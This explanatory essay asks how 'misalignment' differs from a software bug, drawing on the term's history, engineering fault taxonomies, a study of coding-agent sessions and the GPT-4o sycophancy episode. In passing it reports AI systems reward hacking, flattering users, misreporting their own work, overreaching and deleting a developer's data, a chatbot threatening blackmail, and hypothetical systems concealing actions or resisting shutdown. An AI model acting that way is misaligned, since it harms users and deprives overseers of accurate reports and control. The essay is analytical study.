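# What "misalignment" means, and how it differs from a software bug

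## What alignment, bugs and failures are

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, "alignment" means the fit between what a system does or aims at and what people want from it, and "misalignment" means a lack of that fit. A software bug is a defect in a system's code, training or specification that can make it behave wrongly. The two ideas overlap because both concern systems that do things nobody wanted, and AI researchers disagree about how to distinguish them.

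Some of the disagreement is about words. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and remark that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. Eight scientists drafted the document, and more than a hundred participants from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025. Even so, its drafters warn in the glossary that researchers use definitions that are not equivalent, and they do not claim that their own are better. The phrase "intended behaviour" is also ambiguous, because it means what a particular person or body wanted the system to do, and a developer, a user, an operator and society at large may want different things.

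### How the word entered AI

The concern about misalignment is decades older than the term. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. He argued that the designer of such a machine loses any working understanding of how it reaches its conclusions. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people use a machine too fast for them to interfere with, he wrote, "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one they truly want. Wiener was warning about both a wrong purpose and a lack of time to correct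 it, but later writers mostly quote him on the purpose.

In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, that has different values and that it cannot simply trust. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, used the phrase "value alignment" for a version of this problem in which the principal is a user and the agent is a piece of technology. Few people cited the paper.

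The phrase spread after Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, adopted it in 2014. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers had worked on machines that maximise a given utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) but had left the choice of function to others. If the function does not match human values, a machine can maximise it very well and still make decisions that any ordinary person would find stupid. Russell called this "value misalignment". He also rejected the usual excuse that the blame for a bad function lies outside the system, saying, "If I behaved that way, you'd say it was my fault." People who use the word still disagree about whether a wrong objective counts against the system or only against the people who supplied it.

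The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very capable AI, had until then called its subject "Friendly AI". Its staff wanted a more neutral name, because "friendly" made the task sound like giving machines kind motives. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled in a forum thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, that Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute in 2014. He added that MIRI left "value" out of the name so that nobody would mistake teaching a machine human values for the whole problem. It is uncertain who coined the term. Another contributor to the thread asked Russell at an event, and he said he had not.

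By 2018 "alignment" had become the prevailing term. A newsletter and a discussion forum both adopted it in their titles that year, according to the chronology in the thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. It had also come to mean several things. Russell used it to mean giving machines the right goals. MIRI used it for the whole task of building very capable machines whose operation in fact turns out well (outcome alignment), including measures such as confining a machine or limiting its abilities. Paul Christiano, who had earlier called his subject "AI control", narrowed the word to whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants (intent alignment).

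Alignment still has no single agreed meaning. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford computer science course, gives four possible definitions: an aligned system does what people intend, what they prefer, what is in their best interest, or what is morally right. A chatbot that flatters a user who enjoys flattery may satisfy the user's preference but harm their interests, which would make it aligned under the second definition and misaligned under the third.

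### Faults, errors and failures

Computer engineers started work on a common vocabulary for systems that go wrong in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) presents a mature version, which distinguishes between terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from what it should deliver. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, or what an investigator judges or supposes the cause to be. "Bug" is one of several informal words for a kind of fault.

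A small program can illustrate all of these. Suppose the owner of an online shop writes down a rule that shipping is free for orders of £50 or more and costs £4 for smaller orders. A programmer turns the rule into four lines of Python.

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4
```

The fault is in the second line, which should read `total >= 50`. It can have no effect for months while customers place orders of £30 or £72. Then somebody orders goods worth exactly £50, and the program produces a charge of 4 instead of 0. That wrong value in the computer's memory is the error. It has no further effect if the customer abandons the basket, but if the customer pays, the shop takes £4 too much, and that is the failure.

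A *specification* is a fixed statement, written or otherwise, of what a system should do. Here it is the owner's rule. *Verification* means checking the system against its specification, and a single test with an order of £50 would have exposed the shop's mistake. The mistake is an implementation bug because the rule was right and the programmer's code did not follow it. For some critical software, engineers can also prove that the system meets its specification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its makers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

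Once the programmer corrects the line, the program meets its specification for every possible order. But customers discover that they can order £55 worth of clothes, pay nothing for shipping, and send £40 worth back. The owner meant free shipping to reward large sales and is giving it away on small ones. This is a specification bug, which means the system meets a specification that leaves out part of what the owner wanted. Comparing the code with the rule can't reveal it. Somebody has to ask whether the rule is what the shop needs, which engineers call *validation*. Russell and colleagues sum up these two checks as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?"

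Avižienis and colleagues count both of the shop's troubles as failures. They judge failure by what people intend the system to do, which they call its function, even where the written description is incomplete or wrong. They acknowledge that failures "can be subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences. The owner who goes through the returns in March may decide that the rule had been wrong since January, while the marketing manager, who likes the extra orders, sees no failure. The engineers' idea of failure therefore already depends on what people intended, and some writers conclude that misalignment is just another kind of bug.

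The taxonomy also covers bad intent, but only in people. Malicious faults are those that somebody introduces to cause harm, for instance by hiding a Trojan horse in a program. Avižienis and colleagues divide faults without malice into mistakes, where people do something they did not mean to do, and bad decisions, where they do what they meant to do but it turns out to be wrong, often because they traded safety for speed or lower cost. They classify faults from eight such viewpoints and find 31 combinations likely to occur in practice. None of the 31 is a class for systems that have themselves come to work towards something their makers did not choose. They acknowledge that surprises could force a revision of the scheme, including "emergent properties", for which their example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

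### Why a trained model fits the scheme poorly

Song and colleagues define an AI model as a computer program, "often automatically created by learning from data". Learning from data causes trouble for the engineers' scheme. Suppose the shop owner replaces the four lines with a model trained on 100,000 past orders, each with the charge that the staff applied. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs match the records. The model may then charge correctly on nearly every order, though no line in it contains the figure 50. When it charges £4 on an order of £61, the engineer has no line to correct. The training program may be flawless, and the cause may lie in the records, the length of the training, or a pattern across thousands of weights. Something caused the wrong output, so a fault in the taxonomy's sense still exists, but finding it can take a research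 project.

Many models also learn from reward. The model acts, a person or another program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here too, the designers supply a signal and the behaviour emerges from it.

AI systems are also harder to verify, for related reasons. Russell and colleagues point out that engineers verify ordinary software against a fixed and known model of the machine it runs on, whereas AI systems act in environments that their designers only partly know. A theorem about such a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem is true, the system can do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. To illustrate a wrong ψ, they use a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible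 and can empty its own container. The best plan by that measure is to keep dumping the dirt and collecting it again, so the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

Learning makes φ and ψ harder to use. According to Russell and colleagues, the mathematical guarantees for learning systems are probabilistic and mostly rest on unrealistic conditions, such as every example coming independently from one unchanging source. Even under those conditions, a meaningful guarantee requires more examples than anyone can practically collect. No one can prove that ψ is the right requirement either, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to compare it with. This second problem is more serious for a chatbot, since nobody can write down a formal ψ for a good answer to an arbitrary question.

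It is not obvious what a trained model's specification is. A company may publish a document on how its chatbot should behave, but it trains the chatbot on examples and scores that stand in for the document and cover only a small part of what users will later ask. Suppose the document forbids flattery, but the people who scored the training answers tended to prefer flattering ones. If the document is the specification, the flattering chatbot has an implementation bug, because the training failed to produce the behavior the document requires. But if the specification is whatever the scores reward, the chatbot meets it, and the bug is in the scoring. Engineers could tell the shop's two bugs apart because the shop had one written rule and everyone agreed that it was the rule.

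### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

One way training can go wrong is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), explains that this happens because the score is an easily measured stand-in for something that is hard to measure, so a system can score very well and still do poorly by human standards. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might learn to empty its container on the carpet so that it can collect the same dirt again.

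*Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system trained on a correct reward learns a different goal, which shows only in new situations. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the trained system often ran to the end and ignored the coin. It could still run and jump well, so a lack of skill does not explain the result.

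Ordinary bugs can contribute to this. Ji and colleagues list faulty simulators among the causes of unintended solutions, since a system may learn to exploit a programmer's mistake in the simulated world where it trains. They also acknowledge that reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation can be hard to tell apart. Their example is a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless that occasionally produces a harmful answer. The answer alone doesn't show which failure occurred, because that depends on how people scored the model's answers during training. The case looks like goal misgeneralisation if they would have given the harmful answer a low score, but it is reward hacking if in practice they gave high scores to whatever seemed most helpful, because the harmful answer would then have scored well.

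Ji and colleagues treat both as mechanisms of misalignment, but plenty of unwanted behaviour comes from neither. The shop's model might charge the wrong amount because it cannot convert an order from Japanese yen, which is a capability failure. It might also do so because a customer typed in the wrong quantity and the model had no way to know, which is a mistake. The four-line program took £4 too much from its customers, but nobody had a reason to wonder about its goals. A failure must therefore meet some further condition, beyond being unwanted, to count as misalignment.

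## Misalignment as any departure from what people intended

Some writers use "misalignment" in its broadest sense, the behavioural one, to mean any behaviour by an AI system that people did not intend, whatever the reason. In 2023, for example, Ji and colleagues applied the word to undesirable or harmful behaviour that does not comply with human intentions, and noted that it can occur without anyone misusing the system.

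### Definitions in current use

A well-known version of this definition comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which calls a system misaligned if it has "a propensity to exhibit behaviours that conflict with the intentions of" developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as distinct from the ability to do so. The report's glossary adds values and norms to intentions. Elsewhere, the report describes misaligned systems as having *goals* that conflict with what people intend, which is a stronger claim. It also gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them, and calls the chatbot misaligned "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended". This wording is the broadest because it requires neither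 a goal nor a tendency.

In a July 2026 primer for policymakers, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies similarly describes a system as misaligned, at a basic level, when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. The primer's mundane example is a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash instead of driving, to avoid traffic. Its worrying example is a model that lies to serve a deeper goal.

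Both documents sometimes depart from the broad sense. The primer's author, Carter Musheno, later complains that people use "misalignment" for behaviours that differ in seriousness and purpose, and he classes a model's accidental false statements as failures of reliability. The car-wash advice looks like a failure of reliability too. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, so an unreliable system is nearly the same as a misaligned one in the behavioural sense. But they class invented legal precedents as reliability failures and the chatbot's threats as misalignment, although nobody intended either.

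Some uses are broader still. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a list of "misaligned actions" from IBM that includes using an agent for purposes beyond its intended use. In that case, the person departs from the intention. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a paper on designing displays for automated systems, applies the word to any mismatch between a system's operations and conditions in the world. Possible causes include a software bug or an outdated algorithm, and one example is an irrigation system that overwaters fields in a rainy season. *The Shadow Self* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, reserving "misalignment" for behaviour that stems from an agent's own preferences, values or hidden objectives, and "malfunction" for unintentional failures, such as those from insufficient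 training or system error.

### Misalignment in 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to count cases of misalignment in everyday programming. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project while exchanging messages with the programmer. The researchers gathered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers worked in a code editor and others at a command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks. All had chosen to make their logs public.

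Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible through the developer's corrections or objections. The definition covers departures from the developer's instructions and from what the developer meant. They left out preferences, interests and values because chat logs can't provide reliable evidence about them.

A language model, GPT-5.4, processed each session and flagged 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass with the same model rejected nearly half. In about two-fifths of the rejected records, the first pass had mostly flagged conduct that fell short of the model's own standard but that the developer had not complained about. In the rest, it had relied on events or facts that were not in the log. Two experts checked a random 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and accepted 93%.

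The researchers sorted the episodes into seven forms. An episode can have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violating a developer's constraint | 38.3% | The developer wants a minimal database change, and the agent builds a full migration workflow |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 27.0% | The developer asks for pages, and the agent builds a list that scrolls endlessly |
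| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | The agent reports 10 of 10 tasks complete, and the feature then fails because a database column is missing |
| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | The agent writes a test that expects the year 1961 where the function returns 1936 |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.6% | The agent blames old configuration for errors that are in the code |
| Overreach | 10.2% | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape, and the agent changes the format |
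| Errors in running commands | 2.9% | The agent uses syntax that the developer's command line does not accept |

Most episodes were minor. In 90.5%, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. In 8.4%, the agent damaged something that was easy to restore, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. A resolution appears in the logs for only 9.3% of episodes, and in 91.5% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The number of episodes per message fell over time, but constraint violations and misreported work made up a growing share of them.

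Tang and colleagues also looked for causes, but in 26.9% of episodes they could not identify one from the log. They still counted those episodes as misalignment, as the behavioural sense allows. But engineers would describe much of what they counted in other terms. In the faulty implementations, the agent attempts the right task but gets it wrong. This is usually a capability failure or a mistake, and it leaves an ordinary bug in the code. In 15.4% of episodes, the researchers traced the problem to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction, so the developer had contributed to it.

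The count also depends on how people react. An error is recorded as an episode if the programmer complains about it, but leaves no trace in the data if the programmer quietly corrects it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this affects faulty code more than broken constraints, so the gap between 17.8% and 38.3% may partly reflect what programmers choose to complain about. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a method that does not rely on complaints. AI judges search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then consider whether the model caused it. This can find departures that nobody reported, but someone must still decide what counts as a departure.

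### The case for judging by behaviour

In one of the study's most serious episodes, a developer asked for help setting up logins without passwords. The agent changed a cloud service's configuration in a way that replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data. Its later changes would have deleted the store again, and the developer had to stop the agent and recover what they could. The agent may have misunderstood the service or lost track of what it had just done, but the harm was the same either way. A company deciding whether to give such an agent access to its live systems mainly needs to know how often this happens and how much damage it does. The company can learn both from the agent's behaviour, without knowing its motive.

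People also agree more easily about behaviour than about its causes. Two researchers in the coding study independently labelled the same 100 episodes, and they agreed on the form in 79% and on the cause in 65%. These causes were fairly shallow, such as acting too early or losing track of an earlier message. Researchers would presumably find it harder to agree about an agent's aims.

The behavioural sense also doesn't require a theory of machine minds. A definition based on goals requires an account of what it means for a trained model to have a goal, and researchers have not settled that. Bengio and colleagues similarly define dangerous capabilities such as deception purely by outputs and their effects, so that their definitions assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious. The CSIS primer notes that researchers can't fully explain why models deceive or sabotage in staged tests.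 If calling behaviour misaligned required that explanation, people couldn't use the word for the cases that worry them most. Companies face the same problem when they disclose incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior", a description anyone can apply before an investigation finds the cause.

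These are good reasons to collect and report incidents by behaviour. They are weaker reasons to call all of those incidents misalignment, since "failure" would work just as well.

### The traffic jam

In an invented example, a company runs a navigation app that plans routes from live traffic data. After an update, the app slightly prefers routes with fewer turns, accounts for collisions that people report on social media and in the app, steers drivers away from predicted congestion more aggressively, and shows fewer alternative routes. Tests on historical and simulated traffic look good, and most users like each change.

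On 14 January, seven collisions occur within half an hour on an icy road out of a ski resort. The best way round is a county road that is 19 miles shorter than the next alternative and can carry 400 vehicles an hour. The app checks that the road has room for the drivers it diverts around each collision, but it doesn't add up the diversions for all seven, so it can send up to 2,800 vehicles an hour onto the road. There is no phone reception there, so the app gets no data about the jam and keeps sending cars. Over two hours it diverts 5,000 vehicles. The jam grows to 14 miles, and hundreds of people spend the night stranded in the snow.

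Neither the company nor the drivers nor the county intended this, so if the app counts as an AI system, it was misaligned under the CSIS definition. Yet an engineer can explain the event without mentioning any goal of the app. The designers specified that the program check one collision at a time, when it should have checked the road. This is a specification bug, and a modest change to the code would fix it. If the navigation app was misaligned, so was the online shop's four-line program that charged £4 for shipping an order of exactly £50. "Misalignment" then covers all faulty software and means no more than what Avižienis and colleagues already called "failure".

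A defender of the broad view might apply the word only to AI. Suppose the app's traffic forecasts come from a trained model and programmers wrote the rest by hand. The jam would then be misalignment, but a jam caused by a rival app with hand-coded forecasts would be a plain bug, even if the same missing sum caused both. The defender could avoid this odd result by requiring that the trained part be responsible. But that is a condition on causes, and the behavioural view was attractive because it didn't need one.

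The defender could also accept that all faulty software is misaligned. This is consistent, but it makes the word less useful. The CSIS primer, for example, recommends that a US government body develop common templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour. Under the primer's basic definition, officials using those templates would have to record bad directions to a car wash alongside attempts at blackmail, and would need a second term to tell them apart.

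Another reply is that the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* requires a *propensity*, which one traffic jam doesn't establish. This requirement excludes flukes, such as a chatbot producing one bizarre sentence in ten million conversations. But bugs are rarely flukes. The app would overload any small road near a cluster of collisions, and the shop's program overcharged on every order of exactly £50. Conventional software usually produces the same output from the same input, so it is often more consistent than a language model, and its propensities are if anything easier to establish. The requirement may also exclude cases that people want to include. Eleven episodes of lasting damage in 16,118 are weak evidence of a tendency in any particular agent, but in some of them agents published a release without permission or deleted a developer's unsaved work.

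Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines misalignment slightly differently, as a system's tendency to *use its capabilities* in ways that conflict with what people want. This would exclude the shop's trained model that can't convert yen, since it has no such capability to use. The navigation app is a less clear case. One could argue that it wasn't able to total its diversions, which makes the jam a capability failure, or that it was able to direct traffic and used that ability to overload a road. Both descriptions fit its behaviour, and choosing between them depends on what the system could have done instead, which a record of what it did may not show.

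The definition works better where Bengio and colleagues use it, in a discussion of how people might lose control of AI systems. They argue that losing control would require a system with the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The behaviours they have in mind are giving false information, concealing actions and resisting shutdown. No ordinary navigation app conceals its actions or resists shutdown, so the context makes readers unlikely to confuse misalignment with a routing bug, even though the definition itself doesn't distinguish them.

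### Whose intention counts

Bengio and colleagues let context determine whether the relevant intentions are those of developers, users, a community or society. A problem with an OpenAI chatbot in April 2025 showed how much can depend on whose intentions are chosen.

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as praising people. On Sunday 27 April, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day they began restoring the previous version.

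OpenAI says it trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably favoured flattery, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited it. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because users had responded well.

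In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five things a system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A user might ask the April version of ChatGPT for its opinion of a reckless business plan and get warm approval.

- The model has followed the *instruction*, since it gave an opinion.
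- It has failed the user's *intention*, if he or she wanted to find out whether the plan was sound.
- It has satisfied a *preference*, if the user clicks the thumbs-up button.
- It has harmed the user's *interests*, if he or she then invests a life's savings in the plan.
- Whether it has respected the user's *values* depends on how much he or she cares about honesty compared with encouragement.

The answer would also vary from user to user. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference".

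Commentators disagreed about what had been misaligned. Many treated the episode as one of the first big alignment problems to reach a mass-market product. Willison called it "an AI personality bug" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post on his software blog, and compared OpenAI's explanation to the report that engineers write after an outage. Others thought the misalignment lay outside the model. OpenAI soon made ChatGPT less sycophantic, so in their view its methods for steering the model worked. They saw a conflict between the company's product goals and its concern for safety, or between what users say they want and what they click on.

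These views are more compatible than they seem. OpenAI had already published a document on how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The model was misaligned in the behavioural sense because it departed from that document, even though it probably behaved much as one would expect given the signals OpenAI chose to train it on. The commentators who blamed the company were mostly explaining why the model departed from the Model Spec, and a company can be responsible for a departure that still shows up in the model. Anyone who calls a model "misaligned" therefore needs to specify what it is misaligned with, and with whose wishes.

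OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the trouble. The navigation company could have said the same about the traffic jam. Someone who calls GPT-4o misaligned *only* because its behaviour departed from what people intended has no reason to exempt the app. There may be a real difference, for instance that training gave the model a general tendency to please people across all sorts of conversations, but that is a claim about what the model learned and goes beyond the fact that its behaviour was unwanted.

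### When the intention is fixed

Großmann's main objection to the behavioural sense is that intentions are easy to reconstruct after something has gone wrong. Nobody can observe an intention directly, he argues, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If nobody fixed the intention beforehand, people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended, and "misalignment" becomes an irrefutable explanation for every failure. Used this way, the label would also be a poor guide to the system, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

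He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time and not only by its result. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, the system would become misaligned decades afterwards under a test based on consequences, even though what it did had not changed. Such a test also needs a cutoff date for consequences, and it is hard to see how anyone would choose one.

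This is a strong argument against relying only on outcome alignment, meaning whether running a system in fact brings about what people want. It is much weaker against a behavioural view in which people fix the target in advance. Großmann accepts this and recommends assessing alignment against intentions or other targets settled before the event. The GPT-4o episode meets that condition, because OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the April update.

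The evidence from the coding study is more mixed. A developer who asks for a minimal change has decided what they want before the agent starts work. The developer who asked for pages and got endless scrolling may have wanted page buttons from the beginning, or may have realised this only on seeing the result. Tang and colleagues observe that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced. In 44.1% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent, the request had left a significant gap.

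Even the case of the destroyed user accounts is less clear than it looks. The researchers classified it as a constraint violation, a category they define by *explicit* constraints, but they describe a constraint that the agent should have inferred once the data loss became visible. That criticism is fair for the later changes, which would have deleted the accounts again. For the first deletion, it comes close to the reconstruction that Großmann warns about.

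Still, the first deletion seems to have gone against the developer's intentions, even though the developer had not written "do not delete my users". People have many wishes that they never state. Negligence law doesn't require a written warning either, only that the danger was knowable. A similar test for AI would be whether the developer would have objected beforehand if someone had described the possible result. The developer would surely have objected to losing the accounts. The answer about page buttons is uncertain, and in 2000 few people would have objected to the Transformer. This test requires judgement, and it allows one of the senses of "intention" that Großmann finds slippery, but it rules out objections that depend on later knowledge.

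Großmann also worries that it is hard to fix a target because people disagree about values and change their minds. AI systems may themselves cause the change. If millions of people grow used to flattering chatbots, for example, they may come to regard flattery as normal and say in a later survey that they prefer it, although the Model Spec discouraged it. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, which would avoid the need to find one correct set of values. Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming such a set exists, but replies that people must then agree on what a fair process is. The difficulty is smaller for a single incident, because an investigator can name a document or a request, give its date and compare the behaviour with it, even if other people would have preferred a different target.

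Fixing the target in advance answers much of the complaint that the term is untestable, but the term remains just as broad. The navigation company's software had a check to keep diverted traffic within a road's capacity, which is good evidence from before 14 January that the company did not want to overload the county road. The app departed from that intention because of a bug, so the failure still counts as misalignment under this definition.

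## Misalignment as not trying to do what the operator wants

Nobody would describe the navigation app as trying to strand drivers in the snow. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined alignment by what a system is trying to do. He calls an AI system, A, aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In this narrow sense, a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what its operator wants, whatever the outcome. Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk.

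Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the operator wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that the operator would mind. Learning more would make the person a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because Christiano uses "aligned" only to describe motives.

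### Apples and oranges

Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Whether A is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how one reads the phrase. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), A is trying to do what H wants, because A went to the shop with the aim of doing whatever H wants. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), A is not, because H in fact wants oranges and A is trying to get apples. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so he calls A aligned.

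An assistant can also try to do what H wants without doing it because H wants it. For example, an assistant that earns a commission on oranges might buy them for anybody. If H wants oranges, H gets the right fruit, but the assistant is still misaligned by Christiano's definition.

A could have avoided the mistake by asking. Christiano expects an aligned system to consider asking, weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. The system is still aligned if it misjudges this too and doesn't ask when H would have welcomed the question.

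### Harm without misalignment

Buying the wrong fruit does little damage, but under this definition an aligned system can also make much worse mistakes. Some people in AI safety illustrate this with two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A control system called MCAS lowered the plane's nose when it seemed to be pointing too high. On both flights a sensor gave MCAS false readings, and it kept pushing the nose down. MCAS did what its designers had built it to do with the data it had, so on a loose reading of Christiano's definition it was aligned.

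That reading is too loose. MCAS had no representation of what Boeing or the pilots wanted, so it can't have been trying, *de dicto*, to do what they wanted. Christiano says that alignment may be a meaningless concept for systems with very low capabilities, such as an assistant that can't recognise H. On this view, MCAS, the navigation app and the online shop's four-line program are neither aligned nor misaligned. They had bugs, which engineers already have terms for. This is an advantage over the behavioural sense, which gave no good reason to exclude the app.

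The narrow sense would also lower the count of misalignment in Tang and colleagues' study of coding agents. It would exclude most of the faulty implementations as capability failures or mistakes, since the agent was attempting the right task. It would also exclude many of the misread requests. The violated constraints would have to be judged case by case. An agent that has lost track of a message from an hour ago may still be trying to do what the developer wants, but one that has the message in view and disregards it probably isn't. These judgments would be hard to make, since even the researchers often disagreed about what had caused an episode.

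### Why Christiano drew the line at motives

Christiano preferred his definition to a broader one because he thought the broader one included many problems that were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, explained the first reason in a comment on the post. A system trying to help people will make mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause something like human extinction than one with other aims. In the interview with Filan, Christiano accepted a comparison between a misaligned system and a bad employee, but asked listeners to imagine ten such employees for every human, doing nearly all the work that requires thought and taking the orders in most armies. People who noticed that things were going badly might have nobody else to delegate to, and the systems might be able to stop them from changing course. He guessed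 that the risk of failing at alignment makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already accounts for the chance of success.

In the fruit example, H can correct the apple mistake by telling A about oranges. The same information would not redirect an assistant that is working for a commission, and might help it hide what it is doing. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe a real conflict of this kind. Under a conception they call "task reliability", a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible, so reducing a chatbot's invented facts makes it more aligned. People who worry about AI systems taking control may object to the same improvement, because it makes the system more competent without changing what it pursues. This disagreement is easy to miss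 when both groups call their goal "alignment".

Christiano later withdrew part of his argument. He wrote to critics that it is bad to use a definition to promote some research and demote the rest, and that he shouldn't have mentioned urgency and techniques as he did. He still thought the problem of motive was distinct enough to need its own name, so that people could discuss it separately and disagree about its importance.

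### The objections of Wei Dai and MIRI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, pressed Christiano hardest. Dai found it useful to separate motive from competence but denied that all the urgent problems are problems of motive. He was particularly worried that well-meaning systems might corrupt human values. They might give people so much power, so quickly, that moral judgement can't keep up, offer irresistible entertainment, or sincerely try to help but produce moral arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive. Under Christiano's definition, these are all mistakes by aligned systems. But they differ from the apple mistake because H notices the apples, whereas people whose values have shifted may be content with the result.

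Shah replied that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai agreed that it would realise this but doubted that it could act on it, because deciding which actions are high-impact already requires some knowledge of what people value.

Dai also complained that Christiano's use of "alignment" could mislead readers. Writers associated with MIRI had already defined alignment as the whole task of making very advanced AI turn out well. A reader who knew that definition and heard that Christiano was optimistic about alignment might conclude that the whole task was going well. Dai suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad problem and calling the narrow one "AI motivation". Christiano answered that this would sound like attributing human psychology to machines, and proposed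 "beneficial AI" for the broad problem instead. He also thought MIRI's definition was absurdly broad. It covers all of AI ethics, and even work on making systems more capable if that improves the outcome, so nearly everyone in the field could claim to be working on alignment.

Christiano and Dai both appealed to earlier uses of the term, but these don't settle their disagreement. An early MIRI document called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano took this to be practically the same as his own definition, while Dai thought "reliably" implied that the system gets the operator what they actually want.

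In a later discussion, a MIRI writer defended the broad usage by comparing it with ordinary speech. When people call two countries aligned, they mean that the countries will act in compatible ways, which depends on circumstances and capabilities as well as goodwill. Another participant pointed out that a system could then want to kill everyone and still count as aligned, as long as it couldn't get away with it. This seems a serious problem for a definition based on outcomes, because the same system would become misaligned if its safeguards were weaker. The MIRI writer accepted that many political alliances work like that. He had given up hope that the word would have a single meaning, and recommended saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters.

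### Intentions, outcomes and true goals

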